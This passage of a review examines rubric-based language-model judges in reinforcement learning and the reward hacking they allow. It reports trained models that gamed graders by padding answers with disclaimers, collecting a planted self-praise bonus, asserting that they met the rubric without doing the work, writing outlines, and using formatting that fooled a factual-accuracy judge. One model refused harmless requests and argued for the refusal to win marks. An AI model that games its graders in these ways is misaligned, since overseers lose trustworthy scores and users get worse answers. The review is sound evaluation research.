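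Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics and had a different grader. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Using larger models did not prevent the exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

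*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with another model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. On a set of difficult medical conversations, the weak judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this, because a judge that is always too harsh or too lenient shifts its whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could produce the pattern. Both teams include researchers from Scale AI and both used GPT-4o-mini, so the second result is not a fully independent replication.

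An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted so large a difference between the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. The answers in that test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained on either judge's scores.

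A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the log-probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference per word fragment, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier. The gap measures how close the model is to what it would write for that rubric, so it presumably cannot reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

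### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel in each case, then wrote a sentence explaining why the judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three families. The examples in the last column apply these families to the shop.

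| Family | Share | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Credits a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them | The criterion requires the 30-day window and a statement that this purchase is too old. The answer gives only the window. |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credits something the answer never states | The criterion requires a clear refusal. The answer mentions the 30 days, and the judge infers the refusal. |
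| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea, or the right topic, in place of the exact claim | The criterion requires the length of the window. Answer C mentions that returns depend on the date of purchase. |

The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one of two required conditions and overlooking the other. The second most common, at 21.1%, was matching the topic without checking the claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly identical and hardly changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading by rubric rather than quirks of one model. This fits with Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that language-model judges and cheaper decision models make errors in the same places.

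That conclusion also weakens the case for blaming the judge alone. A judge can give credit for meeting half of a compound criterion only if the rubric contains one, and Aich and colleagues list such criteria among the faults of rubrics. The judge did not follow its instructions, which were to credit a criterion only if every part was met, but splitting the criterion in two would have made that error less likely.

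*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some further evidence that wording affects verdicts. A simple model trained to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the rubric, without the answer, did better than chance. The paper reports this as an association and does not claim a cause. Even a perfect judge would produce some association, because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

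To test whether weak judges were the whole problem, Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether a model trained with a strong judge wrote better answers than the untrained model. The panel of three judges compared the two models' answers to 500 medical questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

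Without the rubric, the judges' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

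Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the composition of the rubrics is at fault. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading, padded or subtly false in far too many ways to list.

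During training, the share of the presence-based weight that the model earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. On absence-based criteria, it fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the model went from 25.6% to 60.4%. A disclaimer is about the easiest thing for a model to add, since the same sentence suits almost any medical question.

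Some presence-based criteria are harder to satisfy with filler. Nearly half of the total weight was on specific assertions, and one such criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. However, the rubric does not deduct points for false statements elsewhere in the answer. For the same question, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect ones. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

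Some absence-based criteria required the answer to contain no incorrect statements, and the trained model met these slightly more often than the untrained one (39.1% against 36.2%). Yet the same panel rated the trained model lower on factual correctness when judging without the rubric. Either the correctness criteria covered less than they appear to, or even frontier judges check facts less thoroughly when they have a list of criteria to get through. In the second case, the judge would be partly at fault.

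Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, where quality fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

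The evidence that the rubric is at fault has several limits, some of which Mahmoud and colleagues point out themselves:

- They observed that presence-based credit, length and errors rose together. They did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, which would have tested whether the imbalance is the cause.
- They ran each configuration with one random seed, so another run might have come out differently.
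- The reference is a panel of models, and it may share blind spots with the judges it is checking. They compared its verdicts on individual criteria with those of human experts, but report no such comparison for its preferences without the rubric.

There is also a problem with the comparison itself, because the judges without the rubric were following a written standard of their own. Their prompt made conciseness one of the five dimensions, told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and instructed them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That may well be what a patient needs, but it penalises things the training rubrics did not. The safest reading of the 85.8% and the 78.4% is that two reasonable descriptions of a good answer can rank the same pair in opposite orders, even when the same strong judges apply both.

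The conflict was less common on HealthBench. The rubric favoured the trained model while the judges without it favoured the untrained one in 33% of the conversations where both methods picked a winner, compared with 70% of the original questions. The physicians' rubrics are also better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria. This fits the explanation, but the model had never trained on those rubrics, which could also explain the difference.

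*Checking the Checkers* interprets Mahmoud and colleagues' result as showing that a better judge does not fix a badly specified rubric. The review also cites an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, but leaving criteria out did only gradual harm. This should temper claims that incomplete rubrics are ruinous.

### Adding a bias to the judge on purpose

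In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's habits a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by giving the judge a known bias while leaving the rubric alone. They added a bonus to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen surface feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b,$$

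where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set layout. The researchers tried each of them on two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general instructions.

In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while the normal score stalled or fell. This began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers at the start of training, presumably because training then reinforced both together. In the other two combinations, the model never found the bonus. A model trained on medical conversations without the bonus scored 47.4 on HealthBench, but one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, below its 42.8 before training.

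The rubric was the same throughout, so a biased judge is enough to spoil a training run. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real judges. But real judges have also given higher scores to responses that praise themselves.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prepare a model for rubric-based training. In one, the model first imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. It then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and after 600 steps its mean score was 0.83.

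Many of the model's answers consisted mostly of claims that the answer was good. When asked to derive a probability distribution from physics, the model described a derivation but didn't supply it. The response included claims that the derivation was factual and clearly labelled, that the model had written at least 7,000 words, and that the response met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A model prepared by a different method wrote out the formulas and got 0.648.

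A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion. The mean score over all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading lowered it to 0.40.

Neither the criteria nor the judge model changed between the two gradings. Qwen3-32B could notice that the content was missing, but the original prompt had asked only for a list of true-or-false verdicts and had not allowed explanations. So the fault lay largely in the rules for applying the rubric. The stricter prompt may have been too harsh on some answers. For comparison, the researchers report that the other model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded only the 1.7% of that model's answers that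 the search had flagged.

The undeserved marks also made the scores less useful for further training. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and in 41.2% of these groups all eight got full marks. In those groups, the rubric score could not train the model to carry out a derivation instead of only announcing one.

In a separate run, Wang, Shi and colleagues dropped the instruction to maximise the score and asked the larger model only for complete answers. The trained model found another shortcut and wrote outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed what an answer should discuss or provide, and received 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered the run's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. An outline names all the right topics, so a judge that checks topics instead of claims will credit it. A criterion that requires only a mention makes this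 error more likely.

### A formatting style that passed for correct answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that is harder to blame on vague criteria, because the judge only had to compare each answer with a known correct one. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards and tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in their training. In one of the 16 runs, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%, starting around step 400.

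The model hadn't learned the facts, but the style of its answers had changed, with headings, bold type, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". On a fixed sample of 150 questions, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Repeating the judging five times gave between 32.0% and 34.0%, so the errors were systematic. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

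Su then had GPT-4o reformat the answers of other models without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su takes this as proof that formatting alone sways the judge. But formatting may not explain the whole rise, because GPT-4o can produce many of the correct facts itself and could have corrected some answers. Su does not report checking how many answers contained the reference answer after reformatting.

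Lin found that giving judges an official answer made them highly reliable. GPT-4o had one for every question here, but evidently that isn't always enough once a model has trained on the judge's scores. The judge clearly misapplied a simple rule, but the prompt may have contributed, since the grading instructions were long, with many worked examples and special cases. Su later replaced them with five lines asking whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the problem since. Only one run in 16 had shown it before, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence that the shorter prompt fixed it.

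### Judges that reason before scoring

An obvious remedy is a judge that works through the answer at length before scoring it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately. They trained smaller judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which they used as the reference.

Models trained with judges that score immediately earned almost perfect marks from those judges, while their marks from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving one of these judges a rubric for each request brought its verdicts closer to the reference judge's, but the model trained with that judge still exploited it. In this setting, at least, a more detailed rubric wasn't enough to fix a judge that was easy to mislead.

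Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge, but one of them had learned to mislead both judges. The researchers discovered this by reading its answers, which typically refused a harmless request and then gave reasons to approve of the refusal. They rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times but could not prevent this. The same model also did very well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

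This complicates the attempt to measure the judge's share of the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues count a training judge's credit as wrong only when stronger judges reject it, so an answer that misleads all the judges doesn't raise the exploitation rate. GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues' model misled, was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, and its low and steady exploitation rate there looked reassuring. Their panel is harder to mislead than a single reference judge because it uses models from three companies, whereas GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. But only people reading the answers, as Liu and colleagues did, could rule out that the panel also accepted some undeserved credit.

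## The case for scoring each criterion separately

Supporters of itemised scoring argue that one overall score mixes qualities the rubric keeps apart. Suppose a judge gives Answer B eight out of ten. It may have noticed the invented 60-day window but decided that the courtesy and clear instructions outweighed it. Or the polished tone may have made the whole reply seem reliable, so the judge never checked the window against the shop's policy. Psychologists call this spread of a good impression from one quality to others the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. The shop can't tell from the score which of these happened, or which parts of the reply earned the points.

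*Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, sends each criterion to the judge in its own request, so three judges and five criteria mean 15 requests per answer. Each response contains a verdict and a short explanation, and the judge may say that it cannot assess the criterion. A judge checking the return window therefore has no question about courtesy in its prompt, but it still sees the courteous reply, so some halo effect remains possible.

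Separate verdicts also show which criteria a judge handles badly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of which deliberately combine good and bad qualities, such as a natural style with false facts. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the reference labels 87% of the time on factual accuracy and 81% of the time on response length. But it recognised only 14% of the replies that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short. A single overall score would have hidden this weakness, which benefits padded answers.

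The explanations are weaker evidence than the verdicts. A judge may invent its reasons after the fact, as *Autorubric* cautions, so a convincing explanation doesn't show how the judge decided. But the shop can check a verdict against the answer. If the judge marks "States a return window" as met, the shop can find that sentence in Answer B and see that the number of days is wrong. Separate scoring helps the shop find this loophole but doesn't close it, so Answer B still gets the point.

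### Yes-or-no verdicts and a single rating

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) compared the two formats on 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Sixteen models answered each user's last message. GPT-5.2 read each conversation, along with answers from three strong models, and wrote an average of 12.9 criteria for it. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) then scored every answer in both formats.

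In the itemised format, a judge read all the criteria for a conversation in one request and answered yes or no to each. A model's score was the percentage of criteria it met across the benchmark. In the holistic format, which copies the earlier benchmark WildBench, the judge read a checklist as guidance and returned one rating from 1 to 10.

The researchers also tried the itemised format after filtering out 34.9% of the criteria. They discarded any criterion that all 16 models met or all 16 failed, any whose verdict changed when the same judge graded the same answer three times, and any that the two best-scoring models failed but the worst-scoring one passed.

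| | One rating from 1 to 10 | Yes-or-no verdicts | Yes-or-no verdicts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models ranked the same by the two judges that agreed least | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average rank correlation between judges | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average gap between neighbouring models (out of 100) | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |
| Gap between the best and worst model (out of 100) | 33.5 | 33.3 | 48.9 |

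The judges agreed more on rankings when they judged each criterion separately, and most of the improvement came before any filtering. With a single rating, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. That disagreement disappeared in the filtered itemised format. However, the judges' rankings already had a very high correlation of 0.986 with a single rating, so most of the disagreements must have been between models with similar scores.

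Scoring each criterion separately did not widen the gaps between models. The average gap was 2.22 points with separate verdicts and 2.24 with a single rating. It grew by 47% only after filtering removed 34.9% of the criteria, and much of that growth is arithmetic. A criterion that every model meets adds to the total without distinguishing between models. If the discarded criteria had contributed nothing to the differences, removing them would have widened every gap by 54%. Random errors in the scores would have grown in the same way.

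The perfect agreement on ranks should also be treated with some caution, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues used the same judges and models to choose which criteria to keep and then to measure agreement. The figure of 14 out of 16 doesn't have this problem. But they didn't compare any of the scores with human ratings, and such a comparison might reveal a bias that the judges share. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria and was also one of the 16 models. If its criteria favoured the kind of answers it tends to give, the scores from all three judges would have favoured it too.

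The comparison also doesn't show that separation prevented a halo effect. The judge saw all the criteria at once, so an impression formed on one could have influenced the rest. A simpler explanation for the better agreement is that a yes-or-no question leaves less room for interpretation than a scale from 1 to 10, and that averaging about 13 verdicts per answer cancels some errors.

### Fixed criteria, quoted evidence and calibration

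Matching human scores is a harder test than agreement between judges. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system built to reproduce the scores people give when they apply a written rubric. It works in three stages and doesn't retrain the judge.

The system first uses a language model to turn the human rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules on what counts as evidence. Each checklist item belongs to a trait, such as organisation. The system then locks this version and uses it for every text, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.

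Next, the software divides the text into numbered units such as sentences. The judge marks each checklist item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites the evidence for its decision. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules for that kind of item. If trait $k$ has the set of checklist items $C_k$, and $d_j$ is the mark for item $j$, the trait's raw value is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|},$$

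where $|C_k|$ is the number of items. Four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 5/8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this corresponds to 4.125, which the system rounds to 4.

The last stage calibrates the result to human scores. Using 200 texts that people have already scored, Hong and colleagues fit a regression that combines the trait scores and some signals of uncertainty into one number, $z$. They then convert $z$ to the human scale by matching ranks:

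$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big).$$

Here $F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 calibration texts whose number is at most $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same percentile. A text that ranks above 70% of the calibration texts gets the human score at the 70th percentile, rounded to a whole number. This corrects for a judge that is generally harsher or more lenient than people.

The table shows quadratic weighted kappa on ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative student essays. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement with the human scores and 0 for chance agreement, and the quadratic weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

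| Judge model | One overall score | Separate trait scores | Yes-or-no checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

RULERS did much better than an overall score with every judge, and it almost eliminated the difference between a small judge and a large one. The two middle columns also show itemised scoring, but with a smaller advantage. Separate trait scores beat an overall score by 0.01 to 0.22. The plain checklist was about level with an overall score for the GPT models and worse for the larger Llama model. Separation on its own therefore helped the weakest judge most and the strongest judges little.

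RULERS was also the only method in the table calibrated on 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues gave the other methods the same calibration in a further test and report that calibration alone does not account for the gain. One plausible reason is that calibration helps more when scores are separate. Calibrating one overall score can correct for a harsh judge but can do little to change the order of the essays, while calibrating several trait scores can weight each trait by how much it matters to human raters.

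The results were less consistent on summaries of texts, where RULERS was the best method with the GPT judges but not with either Llama judge. For the essays, human raters gave overall scores, which RULERS predicts from separate criteria. If length or fluency swayed those raters, calibration would make RULERS reward the same things.

Checking the evidence has a similar limit. The program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the text, but the criterion determines whether the sentence deserves credit. If a judge quoted "our 60-day return window" as evidence that Answer B states a return window, the quotation would pass. The check would still rule out credit for something the answer never states, which made up about a third of the judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

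### A computed sum and an overall rating from the same criteria

The judge's criteria also have to be combined into a score, and there is more than one way to do it. Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with a single overall rating from the judge. They used the same rubrics and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each kind of score.

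Both versions improved on the untrained model, and the overall rating gave the strongest results. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to the designer. The weakest of their rubric-based methods was also a sum. It applied one generic list of equally weighted items, such as "response is concise", to every question and missed what each question required.

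This result is stronger evidence against combining scores in a weighted sum than against judging each criterion separately. The researchers set the weights by hand, and other weights might have worked better. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* lists alternatives such as weights learned from people's preferences and weights that change during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores and also graded the medical test, so a model that had learned patterns in its grading may have had an advantage. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later found a similar pattern with a different judge grading the test. Scoring the same list of criteria as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness lost by training on a sum.

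Gunjal and colleagues' other experiments show how much a rubric can help even when the judge doesn't score each criterion separately. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained on overall ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. When the judge used a rubric for each question but still gave one overall rating, the model scored 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians and 35.9% with rubrics written by a language model that had access to reference answers.

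The same paper also tested whether judges of various sizes preferred a physician-approved answer to a deliberately worsened copy. A rubric improved accuracy at every size, and small judges gained the most. However, these judges also gave a single rating instead of scoring each criterion separately.

### Separate scores that move together

Itemised scoring can limit the halo effect only if the judge's verdicts on different criteria are reasonably independent. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt told them not to mix the criteria. In a single reply, each judge gave a verdict on each criterion, considered how much each should count for that question,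 and then gave an overall verdict.

For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. The five criteria therefore amounted to nearly a single score. A judge would produce this pattern if it based all five scores on one general impression.

There are other possible reasons for such high correlations:

- The models in this comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022. A model that weak is likely to be worse on nearly every criterion, so some of the correlation is probably real.
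- The prompt linked two of the criteria itself. It told the judge that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeated this under conciseness.
- The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which are all old by now. Newer judges may distinguish the criteria better.

Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the criterion scores explained the overall verdict. They fitted the regression

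$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

in which $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. They also tried a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used whichever fitted better. The unexplained share of the variation was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 70.8% with reasoning and about 90% without.

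The criterion scores were very similar to one another but explained the overall verdict badly. Both findings can hold if the correlations describe how the criteria rank whole models, since averaging over many questions removes noise that remains in the regression on individual comparisons. Some of the unexplained variation was also legitimate, because the prompt asked judges to adjust the weights to the question, while the regression fits one set of weights to all questions. In some settings, the software also failed to read up to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts and recorded them as ties.

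Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who presents criterion scores as the reason for an overall score. With GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent of the four models, the criterion scores still left about a quarter of the variation in the overall score unexplained. Adding up the verdicts avoids this problem because the total is calculated from them by a known formula. But the verdicts may still not be independent, and if courtesy has influenced all five, the sum counts it five times.

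### One criterion at a time

Asking about each criterion in a separate request may not prevent the collapse. When Feuer and colleagues tried this for correctness, conciseness and style, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this to mean that asking about all the criteria together did not cause the collapse. The evidence is fairly weak, because the models would also keep their ranks if some of them really were better all round.

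Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test with newer judges and human labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave about 5,000 verdicts on material from seven public benchmarks, including chemistry answers, medical conversations, learner essays and chatbot dialogues. Each judge did this twice, once with one criterion per request and once with the whole rubric in a single request. It returned one verdict per criterion both times, so the test isolates the effect of reading criteria separately. If a halo effect between criteria were a serious problem, the judges should have been more accurate when they saw one criterion at a time.

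Scoring each criterion separately was generally no more accurate than reading the whole rubric at once. The researchers split the material into nine sets, which gave 27 comparisons between the two methods. Reading the whole rubric was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in three. Only four of the differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, and two of these remained so after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both favoured reading the whole rubric, which raised Luna's accuracy on the learner essays by 5.9 percentage points from 14.1%, and Gemini's by 6.1 points from 29.8%.

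The other two differences favoured separate requests. When given the whole rubric, Luna lost 5.3 points on answers to general-interest questions and Gemini lost 4.5 points on assistant replies. Across all the material except the essays, no judge was reliably better with either method.

The choice of method affected individual verdicts. Luna changed 24.3% of its verdicts between the two methods, Gemini 11.6% and DeepSeek 22.6%. Repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed only 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1%, so random variation doesn't explain all the changes. An unannounced model update could explain some of them, since the two runs were eight days apart. On balance, the changes didn't make the judges more accurate.

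Separate requests also raised the cost, by 82% for Luna, 79% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. These increases were smaller than the 4.9-fold rise in the number of requests, mainly because a judge writes a verdict and its reasons for every criterion either way. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate requests the default in *Autorubric*, so the result goes against their own design choice.

The judges never gave one overall score, so the experiment doesn't show that one would do as well. It also can't rule out a halo effect from the answer itself, because the judges read the full answer under both methods.

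### Errors that the judges shared

Scoring each criterion separately also did not remove the mistakes that the judges shared. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the language-model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the seven sets of material with graded scales, they selected the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts on these cases when they read one criterion at a time, and in 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. The pattern was weaker for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

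On all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Agreement between judges, such as that in *Prosa*, is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right. Combining the judges' verdicts didn't help much, since no panel was reliably more accurate than its best member.

Many of the shared errors were marks that were too low. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower average marks than people did. Human raters put 36.3% of the essay marks in the top two levels of a five-level scale, while Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% there. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite error, leniency, in yes-or-no verdicts, so designers can't assume that judges will always err towards leniency.

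Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how many small mistakes a top essay may contain. Such a gap would mislead a judge equally whether it was given one criterion or all of them. They call this explanation exploratory. It doesn't fit the results for the Decider, which was given the same criteria and matched the essay labels almost as often as the raters matched one another (51.0% against 51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing the explanation by giving the judges sample essays for each level of the scale.

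## The case for one overall judgement

An itemised score depends only on the verdicts for the listed criteria. In symbols, it has the form

$$S(x) = f\big(g_1(x), \dots, g_d(x)\big),$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $x$, and $f$ is the formula that combines the verdicts. A fault that changes none of the verdicts can't change the score. Answer B gets five out of five on the shop's criteria, and so would an equally courteous and well laid-out reply that gave the correct 30-day window and a sensible next step. No choice of weights can put the correct reply ahead, because the list has no criterion on which the two differ.

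A holistic judge can respond to anything in the answer. If it has the returns policy, it can give Answer B two out of ten for the invented window, even though the rubric doesn't mention false statements. It could also mark down a reply that insulted the customer or gave away someone else's address, even if the shop hadn't thought of these faults beforehand.

Judges do seem able to notice faults that a list leaves out, since Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric. But a holistic judge is still given the rubric, and may consider only what the rubric mentions. A judge that is free to respond to anything in the answer can also be swayed by length and a confident tone.

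### Partial credit in mathematics contests

Evan Chen, who coaches students for mathematics contests and blogs as vEnhance (2024), makes a related argument in *Against exploitable rubrics*. His subject is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, where human graders mark each proof out of 7. Chen summarises the traditional scale like this:

| Mark | Work |
|---|---|
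| 7 | The contestant solved the problem |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake that isn't central |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant progress that isn't trivial |
| 0 | Busy work, special cases, a lot of writing |

Some problems split naturally into two parts. On the traditional scale, solving either part earned 2 points and solving both earned 7, so half-solving two problems earned 4 points, less than the 7 for completely solving one. Chen has noticed more and more IMO marking schemes that instead divide the 7 points into chunks and add up those the contestant earns. If the halves are worth 3 and 4 points, a contestant who half-solves four problems gets between 12 and 16 points, while one who completely solves two gets 14.

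Chen gives two reasons why the exact marks matter, beyond how they rank a single pile of solutions. The contest adds marks across six problems, so the size of each mark affects the total. More importantly, this year's rubrics tend to resemble last year's, so marking is a repeated game in which contestants and their coaches learn what earned points before and prepare accordingly.

Chen calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages a contestant to do anything other than solve as many problems as possible. He argues that contestants don't need to see the rubric itself, because having seen 100 earlier rubrics by the same person would do just as well. His definition concerns incentives, so it can apply to a rubric whose criteria are all sound. One rubric item from the 2018 IMO gave a point for proving that a certain value was impossible. The statement is true and a step toward the solution,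 but Chen's first thought as a coach was that he should tell his students such items can be worth a point.

Adding partial-credit items gives contestants more to exploit. A beginner who doesn't expect to solve anything can work through special cases, hoping one of them is on the marking scheme. An experienced contestant can give up on solving the hardest problem and look for easy points in it. Suppose a seven-point problem contains three easy observations worth a point each, and a contestant has a 30% chance of solving it. Ignoring partial credit, a serious attempt earns 2.1 points on average, while writing down the observations earns 3. On the traditional scale the observations would probably earn 0 or 1, so the serious attempt would be the better choice.

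Partial credit can also reward poor judgement. Chen imagines two students who both see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. Alice realises that the calculation is too long to finish and abandons the approach. Bob starts anyway, gives up after five pages and claims that the result follows. If the setup earned points, coaches would have to train students to write setups they knew they couldn't complete.

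Chen is comfortable publishing the full rubrics for a contest he runs, because he believes knowing them wouldn't change what students do. He would hesitate to publish recent IMO rubrics. He acknowledges the usual argument for generous marking, that low marks discourage students who don't solve much, and grudgingly accepts some easy points on the two easiest problems, but he would rather give students more easy problems to solve.

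### What carries over to judge models

Chen doesn't discuss language models, but reinforcement learning is a repeated game in much the same sense, since a model learns to repeat whatever earned points. His remark about 100 past rubrics applies particularly well to the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Those models never saw a rubric, yet they learned to add safety disclaimers, which were about as easy to write as a special case in a mathematics contest. Chen's test of whether publishing a rubric would change behaviour for the worse is also useful for a rubric that will score a model in training.

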